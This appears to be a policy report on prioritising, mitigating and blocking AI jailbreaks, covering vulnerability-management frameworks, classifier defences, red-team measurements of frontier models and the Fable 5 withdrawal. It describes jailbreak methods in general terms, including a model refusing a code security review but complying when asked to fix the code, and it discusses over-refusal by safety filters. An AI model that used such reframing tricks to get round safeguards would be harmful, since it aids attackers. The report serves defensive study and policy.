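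Agencies must start following the deadlines by December 7, 2026, and many may struggle. The law firm Wiley Rein calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). Tenable cites a Verizon report in which organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. CISA also has little power to enforce its orders. More than 75 percent of civilian agencies missed the deadline for an earlier CISA directive on cloud security, according to *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026).

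The directive's questions also have a gap that matters for AI agents. In SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust welcomes the move away from CVSS but objects that the directive considers only the damage to the flawed component, not whether an attacker could use it to reach more privileged systems. An attacker who jailbreaks an AI agent could likewise reach the other systems it has access to.

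### When there is nothing to install

Directive 26-04 sets deadlines only for fixes. Wiley Rein notes that installing the patch is the default remedy, and that CISA's guidance doesn't address flaws that have no patch.

SSVC's supplier tree has the same problem. Suppose a jailbreak prompt is public and could lead to serious injury. The remaining questions have six possible combinations of answers, and five lead to "immediate". If attackers are already using the prompt, all six do. "Immediate" means the supplier should develop and release a fix as quickly as possible, but its engineers may not know how to make one. A developer with twenty such jailbreaks would have to give them all top priority, and would have no guidance on whether to keep the model running.

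When no fix is available, CERT/CC advises deployers to either mitigate the flaw, which can include shutting down a service, or accept the risk. The tree doesn't help them choose between these, because its outcomes only set how urgently to act.

However, part of the same advice applies even without a patch. After a mitigation changes the answer to one of the questions, the deployer can go through the tree again. For example, an effective firewall rule may change a system's exposure from "open" to "controlled", which may lower the priority enough that no further action is needed. CERT/CC warns that this holds only until someone changes the rule.

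US officials apply the directive in a similar way. An agency that takes a system off the internet may get a longer deadline, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. FedRAMP (2026), the program that certifies cloud services for federal use, doesn't require providers to remove a flaw completely if they mitigate it so that attackers can no longer automate the attack or reach the flaw over the internet.

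An AI developer can borrow the idea but needs to ask different questions. A public chatbot has to stay reachable, so the developer can't reduce its exposure much without withdrawing it. Technical control also matters less than what the chatbot's answer allows someone to do.

### Insulin pumps that nobody could patch

Medical regulators have dealt with unfixable flaws in products that people depend on. In June 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that someone nearby could connect wirelessly to certain older MiniMed insulin pumps and change their settings, giving the patient too much or too little insulin. The manufacturer, Medtronic, could not adequately update the pumps. The FDA knew of no confirmed case of harm from this.

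The FDA recommended that patients switch to newer models. Until they did, it advised them to keep the pump under their control, keep its serial number private, pay attention to its alarms and monitor their blood sugar closely. Security specialists call such measures compensating controls, because they reduce the risk while the flaw remains. Patients accepted some risk for a while, mitigated it, and eventually stopped using the flawed product.

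These controls worked partly because an attacker had to be near the patient. Patients also had good reason to follow the advice, since they were the ones in danger. With a jailbreak, the attacker can be anywhere, and potential victims can't do much about a model they may never have used.

CISA took a stricter approach to routers, firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a network that no longer get security updates from their makers. A February 2026 directive tells agencies to find and remove these devices over 24 months, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices*. Removal is easier to require when an agency can buy a supported replacement. An AI developer often can't offer a replacement that fixes the problem, because its next model will probably be open to jailbreaks too.

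### A decision tree for jailbreaks

The tree below is this report's own illustration of how SSVC's method could lead to the three actions open to an AI developer. Nobody has tested it. It uses five questions, two of which borrow from CJS:

- **Capability gain:** Does the jailbreak give attackers nothing beyond existing tools, a moderate gain, or a severe one that could contribute to mass casualties or the failure of essential services?
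- **Exploitation:** Is there no working technique in public, is a working technique public, or are attackers using one?
- **Breadth:** Is the jailbreak narrow or broad?
- **Reach:** Is the model a chatbot that only answers, or an agent that can use tools and other systems?
- **Cost to legitimate users:** Would the best available safeguard short of a block disrupt little honest work, or a lot?

The developer reads down the table and stops at the first row that fits.

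| Situation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| No capability gain | Accept |
| Severe gain, and attackers are using the jailbreak | Block |
| Severe gain, a working technique is public, and the jailbreak is broad or affects an agent | Block |
| Any other severe gain | Mitigate, whatever the cost to users |
| Moderate gain, and attackers are using the jailbreak | Mitigate, whatever the cost to users |
| Moderate gain, and the safeguard costs users little | Mitigate |
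| Moderate gain, and the jailbreak is broad and affects an agent | Mitigate |
| Any other moderate gain | Accept |

There are 72 possible combinations of answers. Thirty lead to accepting the flaw, 28 to mitigation and 14 to a block.

Suppose someone publishes a prompt that gets a coding agent to find security holes somewhat better than public scanners can. The prompt works on many kinds of software, and any filter that stops it would also stop a lot of honest debugging. The outcome is "mitigate" because the gain is moderate, no attacker is known to be using the prompt, and the jailbreak is broad and affects an agent. The developer could limit the agent to code that its user can prove they own. If the limit works, attackers can no longer use the prompt on other people's software, and the developer can accept the remaining risk.

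Suppose people can use a public prompt to get expert-level help with a dangerous pathogen, and the prompt also works on a wide range of other requests. The outcome is "block", and the developer can choose the smallest block that protects people, such as refusing all requests in that area of biology or limiting them to approved researchers. If engineers then build a filter that reliably stops the prompt, no working technique is public any more, and the outcome falls to "mitigate". The engineers have to keep the filter running and test variants of the prompt, because a small change could get past the filter and make a block necessary again.

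Parts of the tree are debatable. If the gain is severe, harm to legitimate users doesn't affect the outcome, so a block could deprive thousands of biologists of a useful tool because of one prompt. Two jailbreaks rated "moderate" might differ a hundredfold in the harm they could do, but the tree doesn't distinguish between them. A developer that wants to keep a product on sale could also choose its answers to avoid a block, which would be hard to detect unless the developer published its answers and reasons.

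Resilient Cyber observes that SSVC depends on data that are still incomplete, and this tree would need even scarcer data. CISA supplies most of the answers SSVC needs for federal agencies, but nobody publishes a catalog of jailbreaks that attackers are known to use, so "no evidence of exploitation" may only mean that nobody has looked.

### Comparing the harm prevented with the cost

A tree uses categories where a calculation would use quantities. If a developer can estimate the quantities, it can compare the expected loss that a mitigation prevents with what the mitigation costs. Mitigation is worthwhile when:

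p × h × (1 − s) × r > c

Here p is the chance that someone exploits the jailbreak in a given period, such as a year, and h is the harm if they do. The variable s is the share of attackers who would get the same help elsewhere, so 1 − s is the share who depend on this model. Finally, r is the reduction the mitigation achieves, and c is its cost over the same period, including the burden on honest users.

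All the numbers in these three cases are invented:

| Case | p | h | s | r | Loss prevented | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and mild: better scam messages | 0.95 | $2 million | 0.5 | 0.6 | $570,000 | $300,000 | Mitigate |
| Rare and catastrophic: help toward an epidemic | 0.00001 | $1 trillion | 0.1 | 0.5 | $4.5 million | $20 million | Accept |
| Available elsewhere: known hacking methods | 0.5 | $50 million | 0.98 | 0.8 | $400,000 | $1 million | Accept |

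In the scam case, the harm is small but almost certain, and a fairly cheap filter prevents harm worth nearly twice its cost. A developer can evaluate a block with the same formula, using an r close to 1 and a higher cost. Removing the feature would prevent $950,000 of harm but might cost users $5 million. Compared with the filter, the block prevents $380,000 more harm and costs $4.7 million more, so the filter is the better choice.

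The hacking case depends almost entirely on s. If 90 percent of the attackers could get the same help elsewhere instead of 98 percent, the loss prevented would rise from $400,000 to $2 million, and mitigation would be worthwhile. Few developers could estimate s precisely enough to tell those figures apart. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) attempts to measure a related quantity, "uplift", in real cases of misuse. Uplift is how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have caused without it, and the report looks at the speed, scale and depth of the attack. But high uplift doesn't imply a low s, because an attacker who gains a lot from AI may still be able to get the same help from another company's model.

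The result also depends on whose losses the developer counts. Scam victims bear most of h, while the developer and its users bear c. A company that counted only its legal costs and the damage to its reputation might put h at $200,000 in the scam case. The filter would then prevent $57,000 of loss, and the company would accept the flaw even though it is worth mitigating for society as a whole.

Estimates of r also need care. A filter may stop 90 percent of attempts that use a known prompt, but if most attackers then switch to another jailbreak of the same model, it will reduce harm by much less.

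### When the chance is tiny and the harm is vast

The tree and the formula give the same result for the scam case if attackers are already using the jailbreak, and for the hacking case if a 98 percent share counts as no capability gain. For the epidemic case, the formula leads to accepting the flaw, but the tree requires mitigation, however burdensome, because the capability gain is severe.

The formula's answer here is sensitive to p, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten. If p is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the mitigation prevents $45 million of expected loss and is clearly worth $20 million. If p is 1 in a million, it prevents $450,000, which clearly does not justify spending $20 million.

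Experience can't establish how likely a catastrophe is. EPSS can forecast attacks on software because sensors have recorded thousands of exploited flaws, but there is no such record for catastrophes. If the chance is the same each year, ten years without a catastrophe would still not rule out an annual chance as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out an annual chance above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without one.

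An analyst can instead divide the attack into steps, such as obtaining materials and avoiding detection, and estimate each one. This is a good way to find where a safeguard would help most. But if each of five estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, their product could be wrong by a factor of 243 in either direction. In the epidemic case, the loss prevented could then be anything from about $19,000 to $1.1 billion.

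Another problem is that h can be so large that almost any mitigation looks worthwhile, however unlikely the worst outcome is. A developer that acted on every such calculation could end up blocking ordinary chemistry lessons.

These difficulties are the main argument for fixed thresholds. A developer decides in advance not to offer a capability to the public unless its safeguards pass a specific test. It can then test what the model can do and how long the safeguards hold out against skilled attackers, instead of estimating p each time. A limit set in advance is also harder to argue away when a launch is near, and outsiders can check whether the developer kept to it.

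Critics can reply that thresholds also rest on estimates. Whoever sets a threshold has to judge which capabilities are dangerous enough to justify the downsides of a limit, which means making a rough guess at p and h without writing it down. It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for the automation of AI research have saturated, meaning models now score too high for the tests to measure further progress. A saturated test can't distinguish a model just over the threshold from one far beyond it.

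The reply is correct, but a threshold requires a difficult judgment once, before anyone has a product to defend, while the formula requires a new guess for every jailbreak. Thresholds therefore make sense for potential catastrophes, and the formula makes sense for harms that happen often enough to be counted.

The formula can still help in the catastrophic cases if the developer uses it to find the value of p above which mitigation is worthwhile. In the epidemic case, that value is about 1 in 22,500. The developer can then ask whether anyone has good evidence that p is lower. If nobody does, accepting the flaw is hard to defend.

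### How developers accept the remaining risk

Developers describe the risk they accept mostly in words. Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August 2026 and covering February to July, rates the danger of catastrophe from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report, according to ai.rud.is. No category is rated above "low". Such a label can record a careful judgment, but readers can't use it in a calculation, and two people who agree on "low" may have very different probabilities in mind.

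*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the report covers three threats: misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. It doesn't cover cyberattacks, so these ratings don't show how much risk Anthropic accepts from the hacking jailbreaks that CJS is meant to grade.

A developer may have to reopen a decision after learning that a safeguard was not fully in place. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. It later found that the classifiers had not been running on some traffic until April 2026. The gap affected 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic retroactively changed its risk rating for known types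 of chemical and biological weapons after disclosing the gap.

For those chats, the classifiers' r was zero, however well they had done in tests. The danger may have been small, since contractors are a more limited group than the public. But Anthropic had accepted the remaining risk for almost a year on the assumption that a safeguard was running. A developer that relies on mitigation needs to check regularly that it is switched on everywhere, which is simpler than checking whether it can withstand a clever attack.

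OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) requires safeguards above a capability threshold but leaves people to judge whether they are sufficient. Before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capability in a field such as biology or cybersecurity, its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the chief executive or an appointee, who makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board can reverse that decision.

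Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic similarly left the final decision to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Naming a person makes clear who is responsible, but at both companies that person also answers for commercial success.

OpenAI's framework calls for a new assessment when a significant change in how it offers a model, such as releasing the weights, makes the previous assessment unreliable. That rule is sensible for whole models, but individual jailbreaks need more specific triggers because a developer may accept dozens of them, each for a different reason. If it accepted a jailbreak because other tools were just as useful to attackers, it should reassess that decision when it releases a more capable model. If it accepted one because the technique was secret, it should reassess if the technique leaks. If it accepted one because the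 model could only answer questions, it should reassess when it first connects the model to a tool.

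## Can safeguards stop whole classes of jailbreak?

Severity scores, exploitation forecasts and decision trees deal with jailbreaks one at a time, but there may be too many for that. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, to test AI safeguards for FAR.AI. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, they count more than 100 million ways to combine these techniques into a jailbreak. Most combinations would probably fail, but a person who spent one minute on each would need about 190 years.

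The alternative is to work on the defenses. A developer tries to make every jailbreak hard to find, and to block each new one and its close variants soon after it appears. Ranking then matters less, because few jailbreaks keep working for long.

If attackers can always find another jailbreak easily, the developer still has to choose which ones to accept. But if one filter can stop thousands of variants, many of the jailbreaks on the developer's list can be fixed and just haven't been yet.

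### What the impossibility proofs show

Anthropic's statement that full robustness is probably impossible is a judgment. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) gives a mathematical argument for a similar conclusion. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026.

Vassilev starts with a policy that makes some prompts unacceptable. A "checker" represents all the guardrails, and it accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of that statement. In the ideal case, the AI system takes prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. There are then infinitely many unacceptable prompts, since anyone can keep lengthening one with harmless text.

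The argument adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

1. Choose a large number *n*, and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits." This is true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because only a limited number of programs are short enough to be exceptions.
2. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of this statement for some prompt. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found such a case, and output the prompt.
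3. The search program would be short. Only the number *n* inside it grows, and writing *n* down takes about log₂ *n* bits.
4. For a large enough *n*, a program much shorter than *n* bits would therefore output a prompt that no such program can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the statement for any prompt.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy. However, the statement the checker can't prove is about a prompt's complexity, not its harmfulness. A filter can block a prompt without knowing its complexity, and a filter that blocked everything would stop every jailbreak. The paper doesn't give the further argument needed to get from the unprovable statement to the conclusion that some prompts will get past any policy.

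Vassilev also extends the theorem to real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, but too large for anyone to test them all. The extension therefore shows a serious practical obstacle, which is a weaker claim than impossibility.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, reach a more precise result about perfect guardrails, which block every forbidden output and let every permitted one through. If a model can produce any finite text, such a guardrail exists only if the policy is "decidable", meaning that some algorithm can always work out whether an output breaks the policy.

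Whether an output contains a banned phrase is decidable, but whether a program would do something harmful when run is not, because no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will ever reach a particular step. When a policy is undecidable in this way, any guardrail that stops all forbidden outputs also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

Even this doesn't determine how often a guardrail fails in practice. A model with a maximum output length has a finite number of possible outputs, so a perfect guardrail exists in principle, although nobody may know how to build it. Amer and colleagues also prove that, for any pattern of use and any chosen error rate above zero, some guardrail blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones no more often than that rate, but the proof doesn't give a general way to build one.

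A guardrail with a low average error rate can still leave a large risk, because attackers choose their prompts to make it fail. The expected loss per request is at least the share of requests that come from attackers, times their chance of success, times the smallest loss from a success. If attackers make one request in a million, succeed 10 percent of the time and cause at least $10 million of damage per success, the expected loss is at least $1 per request, even if the guardrail handles every other request correctly.

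The mathematical results are more encouraging for AI agents. A monitor that can see and stop every action before an agent takes it can perfectly enforce a ban on a specific list of actions. For example, a company could use one to prevent an agent from ever deleting a database. This doesn't help when the harm comes from the content of a chatbot's answer.

The proofs therefore rule out a general promise to stop every jailbreak without blocking anything harmless. But Vassilev points out that the theorem gives attackers no method for finding jailbreaks, and that adding rules against newly discovered prompts makes finding more of them harder. In an interview with NIST, Vassilev recommends constant testing by "red teams", who attack a system to find its weaknesses, along with regular updates and plans to limit the damage from successful attacks. The goal is to make finding new exploits require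 more than "attackers' resources" allow.

### Blocking a class from a few examples

Google has said that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which is partly why it doesn't run a disclosure program for them. Gleave and co-author Rich Barton-Cooper disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested one way to do this. When a developer observes a new jailbreak, a language model writes many variations on it for different harmful requests. Engineers then train a filter on these variations and on harmless requests, so that it learns to recognize the technique instead of one prompt. In the experiment, the language model attempted 1,000 variations on each of six jailbreak techniques.

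With just one real example of each technique, the filter cut the success rate of new attacks using the same techniques by a factor of more than 240. Attackers would probably adapt, so the researchers also tested altered versions of the techniques, for which the filter had no examples. The success rate of these attacks fell by a factor of more than 15, but about 6 percent of those that had worked before still got through.

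The best filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. The increase may be larger on other requests, because the researchers trained the filter on harmless requests from the same collection they used to measure refusals. They tested GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, all now well out of date. The experiment is best read as early evidence that the method can work.

The method works only after somebody notices the jailbreak, and better models won't remove that limit. Peng and colleagues assumed that a developer could recognize harmful answers after sending them to users. If criminals are using a jailbreak to write thousands of scam messages, blocking it after the first hundred prevents most of the harm. But the block may come too late to stop someone who wanted a single set of instructions for a weapon.

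### Filters that learn what is forbidden

To stop a new jailbreak technique the first time it is used, a filter has to recognize the forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, describes such filters. Developers write a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. The rules might allow college chemistry homework but forbid help with making chemical weapons. A language model uses the rules to generate training examples for the filters, and developers can change the rules and generate more examples when a new threat appears.

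The original system used one classifier to check requests and another to check answers as the model wrote them. In February 2025, Anthropic reported that a prototype had withstood thousands of hours of attacks by human testers but refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the improved version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, compared with using no classifiers. It required 23.7 percent more computation and raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. When Anthropic offered rewards for breaking the system, participants found one universal jailbreak.

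*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to the older classifiers, which judged requests and answers separately. An attacker could disguise both so that neither looked harmful alone. The new system reads each answer together with the request that produced it. This made attacks harder, but the first version needed 50 percent more computing power than the old system.

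The researchers reduced the computation needed by checking in two stages. The first stage is a "linear probe", a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already calculates while writing its answer. The probe checks all traffic using very little compute and passes suspicious conversations, about 5.5 percent of the total, to a stronger classifier. Because the probe doesn't refuse anything itself, it can raise many false alarms without bothering users. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so the system combines their scores for the final decision.

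| | Older system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the safeguards, relative to the older system | 100% | 3.5% |
| Serious flaws found per 1,000 test queries | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| Share of real requests refused | 0.073% | 0.050% |

An attack counts as a serious flaw here if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nobody in the final test found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions.

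The clearest improvement is that the new safeguards need less computing power than earlier ones. They add only about 1 percent to the computing power used to run a model, so the extra computation is no longer much of a reason to go without them.

The evidence for better protection is promising but more limited. Testers made 198,000 attempts to break the new system over about 1,700 hours and found one serious flaw. At the older system's rate, they would have found about 3.7. If flaws turn up at random, testers would have roughly a 12 percent chance of finding one or none even if the new system were no better. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the reward program found universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

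The gain for honest users also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports that refusals fell 87 percent, from the 0.38 percent published in 2025 to 0.05 percent. But in the newer paper's comparison, the older design refused only 0.073 percent of requests. Most of the drop therefore seems to have come from something other than the new design.

### What it takes to break current models

In July 2026, FAR.AI tested whether developers' safeguards stop attacks that are already widely known. Timm and colleagues tried the same 1,500 combinations of jailbreak techniques on four companies' flagship models. They chose 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. The harmful requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of the requests in one area.

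| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over about $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over about $14,200, if one exists |

More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5, and none worked on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The true success rates for the two weaker models are probably higher, because the automated grader missed almost a quarter of the successful attacks when checked against human judgments.

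*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack for which defenses already exist, so "unpatchable" is the wrong description of these attacks. But Google's point about long-term effort is partly right. Timm and colleagues note that the strongest safeguards seem to result from more than a year of work on several layers of defense. A developer with those layers may be able to block a new class of attack quickly, while one without them has a long project ahead.

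Safeguards can also improve in one area without improving in others. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol apply only to the attacks FAR.AI tried. FAR.AI did not test methods that adjust an attack to a model's responses, which cost more but can be especially effective against strong defenses. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Gleave and Barton-Cooper also report that a universal jailbreak has made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks.

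The AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to get past a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025 found a 40-fold difference in the effort needed for certain kinds of harmful request between two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours. The experts still found weaknesses in every system they tested. In May 2026, they got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

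Six hours is an obstacle for someone acting on impulse, but not for a determined criminal, even allowing for the institute's greater skill. In *State of Jailbreaks*, published by FAR.AI, the leader of the institute's red team puts the time at about 30 minutes for some companies' latest models and about five hours for others.

More recent results come from the security company Gray Swan, which measures how often an attack succeeds on a single attempt. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives these rates for three models released in November 2026:

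| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

In a public contest that Gray Swan ran the same month, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break a range of models, and 2.8 percent of the attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.3 percent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only about a quarter of participants broke any model, so skill or persistence evidently still matters.

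These percentages look small partly because they describe one attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 1.4 percent chance per attempt would have a 76 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100. In practice, many attempts fail for the same reason, and a developer may notice the pattern and close the account. A single success is also less useful to an attacker than a universal jailbreak. The Gray Swan and FAR.AI figures are therefore not directly comparable.

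### Cost to break as a guide to priorities

With dollar figures like FAR.AI's, a developer could set priorities by asking where its model is cheapest to break and what would raise that cost most, rather than which jailbreak is worst.

Timm and colleagues estimate the cost of finding a working jailbreak as roughly the price of one attempt, times the number of candidate jailbreaks an attacker must try, times the number of attempts needed to test each one. If an attempt costs 5 cents, one candidate in 50 works, and testing a candidate takes 20 attempts on average, the cost is about $50. Their more detailed estimate also adjusts for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one trick are a smaller weakness than ten different tricks.

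Suppose an attacker can find a jailbreak of type A for $50, type B for $60 and type C for $5,000. Blocking only type A raises the cost of breaking the model from $50 to $60, because attackers can switch to B. Blocking both raises it to $5,000. The developer should therefore treat A and B as a single job, even if a severity scale gives them very different scores.

The dollar amounts are rough. FAR.AI's public summary gives an average cost of $24 for each universal jailbreak found for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5. The more detailed estimate is $206 for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak and must confirm that it is reliable. The models stayed in the same order under all the settings the researchers used, so the comparison between models is sounder than any single price.

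The estimate includes an attacker's query fees but not the work of building FAR.AI's tools or the risk of losing an account, both of which would raise the real cost. It also depends on the developer's prices, so halving a model's price would halve the measured cost of breaking it, even if its safeguards stayed the same.

The $14,200 figure for the two strongest models is a statistical lower limit that depends on how much FAR.AI tested. If FAR.AI had tried more combinations and still found nothing, the limit would have been higher, so the figure can't show which of the two models is safer. The sum is also small for a ransomware gang that expects to make far more from one victim, and even smaller for a government.

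A more basic problem is that only the first person has to pay to find a jailbreak. If someone spends $14,200 to find one and shares it with 1,000 others, the cost is about $14 each. If they post it publicly, it is free for everyone else. Cost to break measures how hard it is to find a jailbreak, but once one is found, the danger depends on how far it spreads and how long it keeps working.

High search costs and quick responses are therefore much more useful together. A jailbreak that costs $14,000 to find and works for a year costs its users about $38 a day. If the developer blocks it after one day, that one day of use costs $14,000, and anyone who wants to continue has to pay for another search. A developer could track both the cost of finding a jailbreak and the time it takes to block one, and work on whichever is weaker.

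Neither number measures harm. FAR.AI partly avoids this problem by testing only dangerous subjects, but it didn't check whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. A developer still has to judge severity to decide which subjects deserve the strongest defenses, but it can do so once per subject instead of once per jailbreak.

### The price in blocked work

Judging safeguards only by how hard they are to break also gives developers an incentive to block too much. A model that refused every question about chemistry would be almost impossible to jailbreak into helping with chemical weapons, but it would be useless to chemists. FAR.AI tested models only with harmful requests, so its ranking can't show whether a strong result came from precise filters or from blocking harmless requests too.

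A refusal rate of 0.05 percent means one request in 2,000, which most people would never notice. But if biologists and chemists sent 1 percent of all requests and received all the refusals, the filter would block one in 20 of theirs.

The constitutional classifiers achieved their low refusal rate on weapons, a subject that few users need to discuss in detail. The rate may not be as low for cybersecurity, where Anthropic gave Fable 5 its large safety margin.

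Blocking answers can also make people less safe. Amer and colleagues point out that a filter may withhold a warning, a remedy, or the information someone needs to notice that the policy is wrong. For instance, a filter on information about a toxin might stop a doctor from finding out how to treat a poisoned patient.

They recommend that policies state how much error is tolerable for a given pattern of use and kind of attacker. For jailbreaks, a developer could set two limits for each dangerous subject. For biological weapons, for example, it might require that a universal jailbreak cost at least $100,000 to find and that the filter refuse no more than one in 1,000 legitimate requests from biologists. If no available safeguard meets both limits, the developer has to relax one or withdraw the capability.

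## When to withdraw a model: the Fable 5 case

In June 2026, the US government limited the release of a leading AI model for the first time. It acted after researchers found a jailbreak in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic took the model offline for everyone. The company, the government and outside security experts disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and they had no common standard for judging this.

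### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's top investors, tested Fable 5's safeguards and found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding, according to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026). On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told White House officials and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it.

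The next day, officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. Fortune (2026) reported that a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived just after 5 p.m. The letter imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model without government approval, even if they were in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

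On June 26, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to proactively look for security risks, collaborate on future releases and report malicious activity.

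Accounts of Amazon's role differ. Nolan reports that Jassy mentioned the jailbreak on a call with officials scheduled about something else, and that they encouraged him to tell Bessent. But We Got This Covered, relaying a Politico report, says Amazon gave feedback the administration had asked for. Nolan and ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* agree that Jassy was worried about leading AI models in general. If so, officials responded to a broad warning by restricting one company.

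The two sides also disagree about Anthropic's first response. In *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company initially refused to do anything because it didn't consider the issue real. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem.

### What the Amazon test showed

Anthropic gave the Amazon paper to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, for an outside opinion. She co-wrote the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She has said Anthropic isn't paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026).

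Her post, Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, describes the test. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to fix the code instead. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the patches.

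Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weak points. Moussouris thinks the request was legitimate defensive work and that Fable 5 was right to help. She concluded that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt to fix it would make the model worse at defense.

In Anthropic's own tests, weaker models found the same flaws and reproduced the report's one exploit demonstration, which supports part of this view. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter making a similar argument. They accepted that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but said other models were already doing this work.

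However, the test provides little evidence about harder flaws. Weak and strong models may all find flaws that are already public or that someone planted, while only the strongest would find a subtle flaw that experts had missed. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but it hasn't published a comparison on flaws that weaker models can't find.

### The government's reasons

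Officials said little in public, so most accounts of their reasons come from unnamed sources. They maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous hacking capabilities, and they weren't persuaded by Anthropic's argument that other models could do the same. According to Johnson's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, the Amazon report also convinced them that more serious jailbreaks would soon follow.

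The best argument for the order starts from Anthropic's own position. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards. If people can easily get past the safeguards, the public version could pose much the same danger. On this view, it doesn't matter that Amazon's particular results were harmless, because only the safeguards made the release acceptable.

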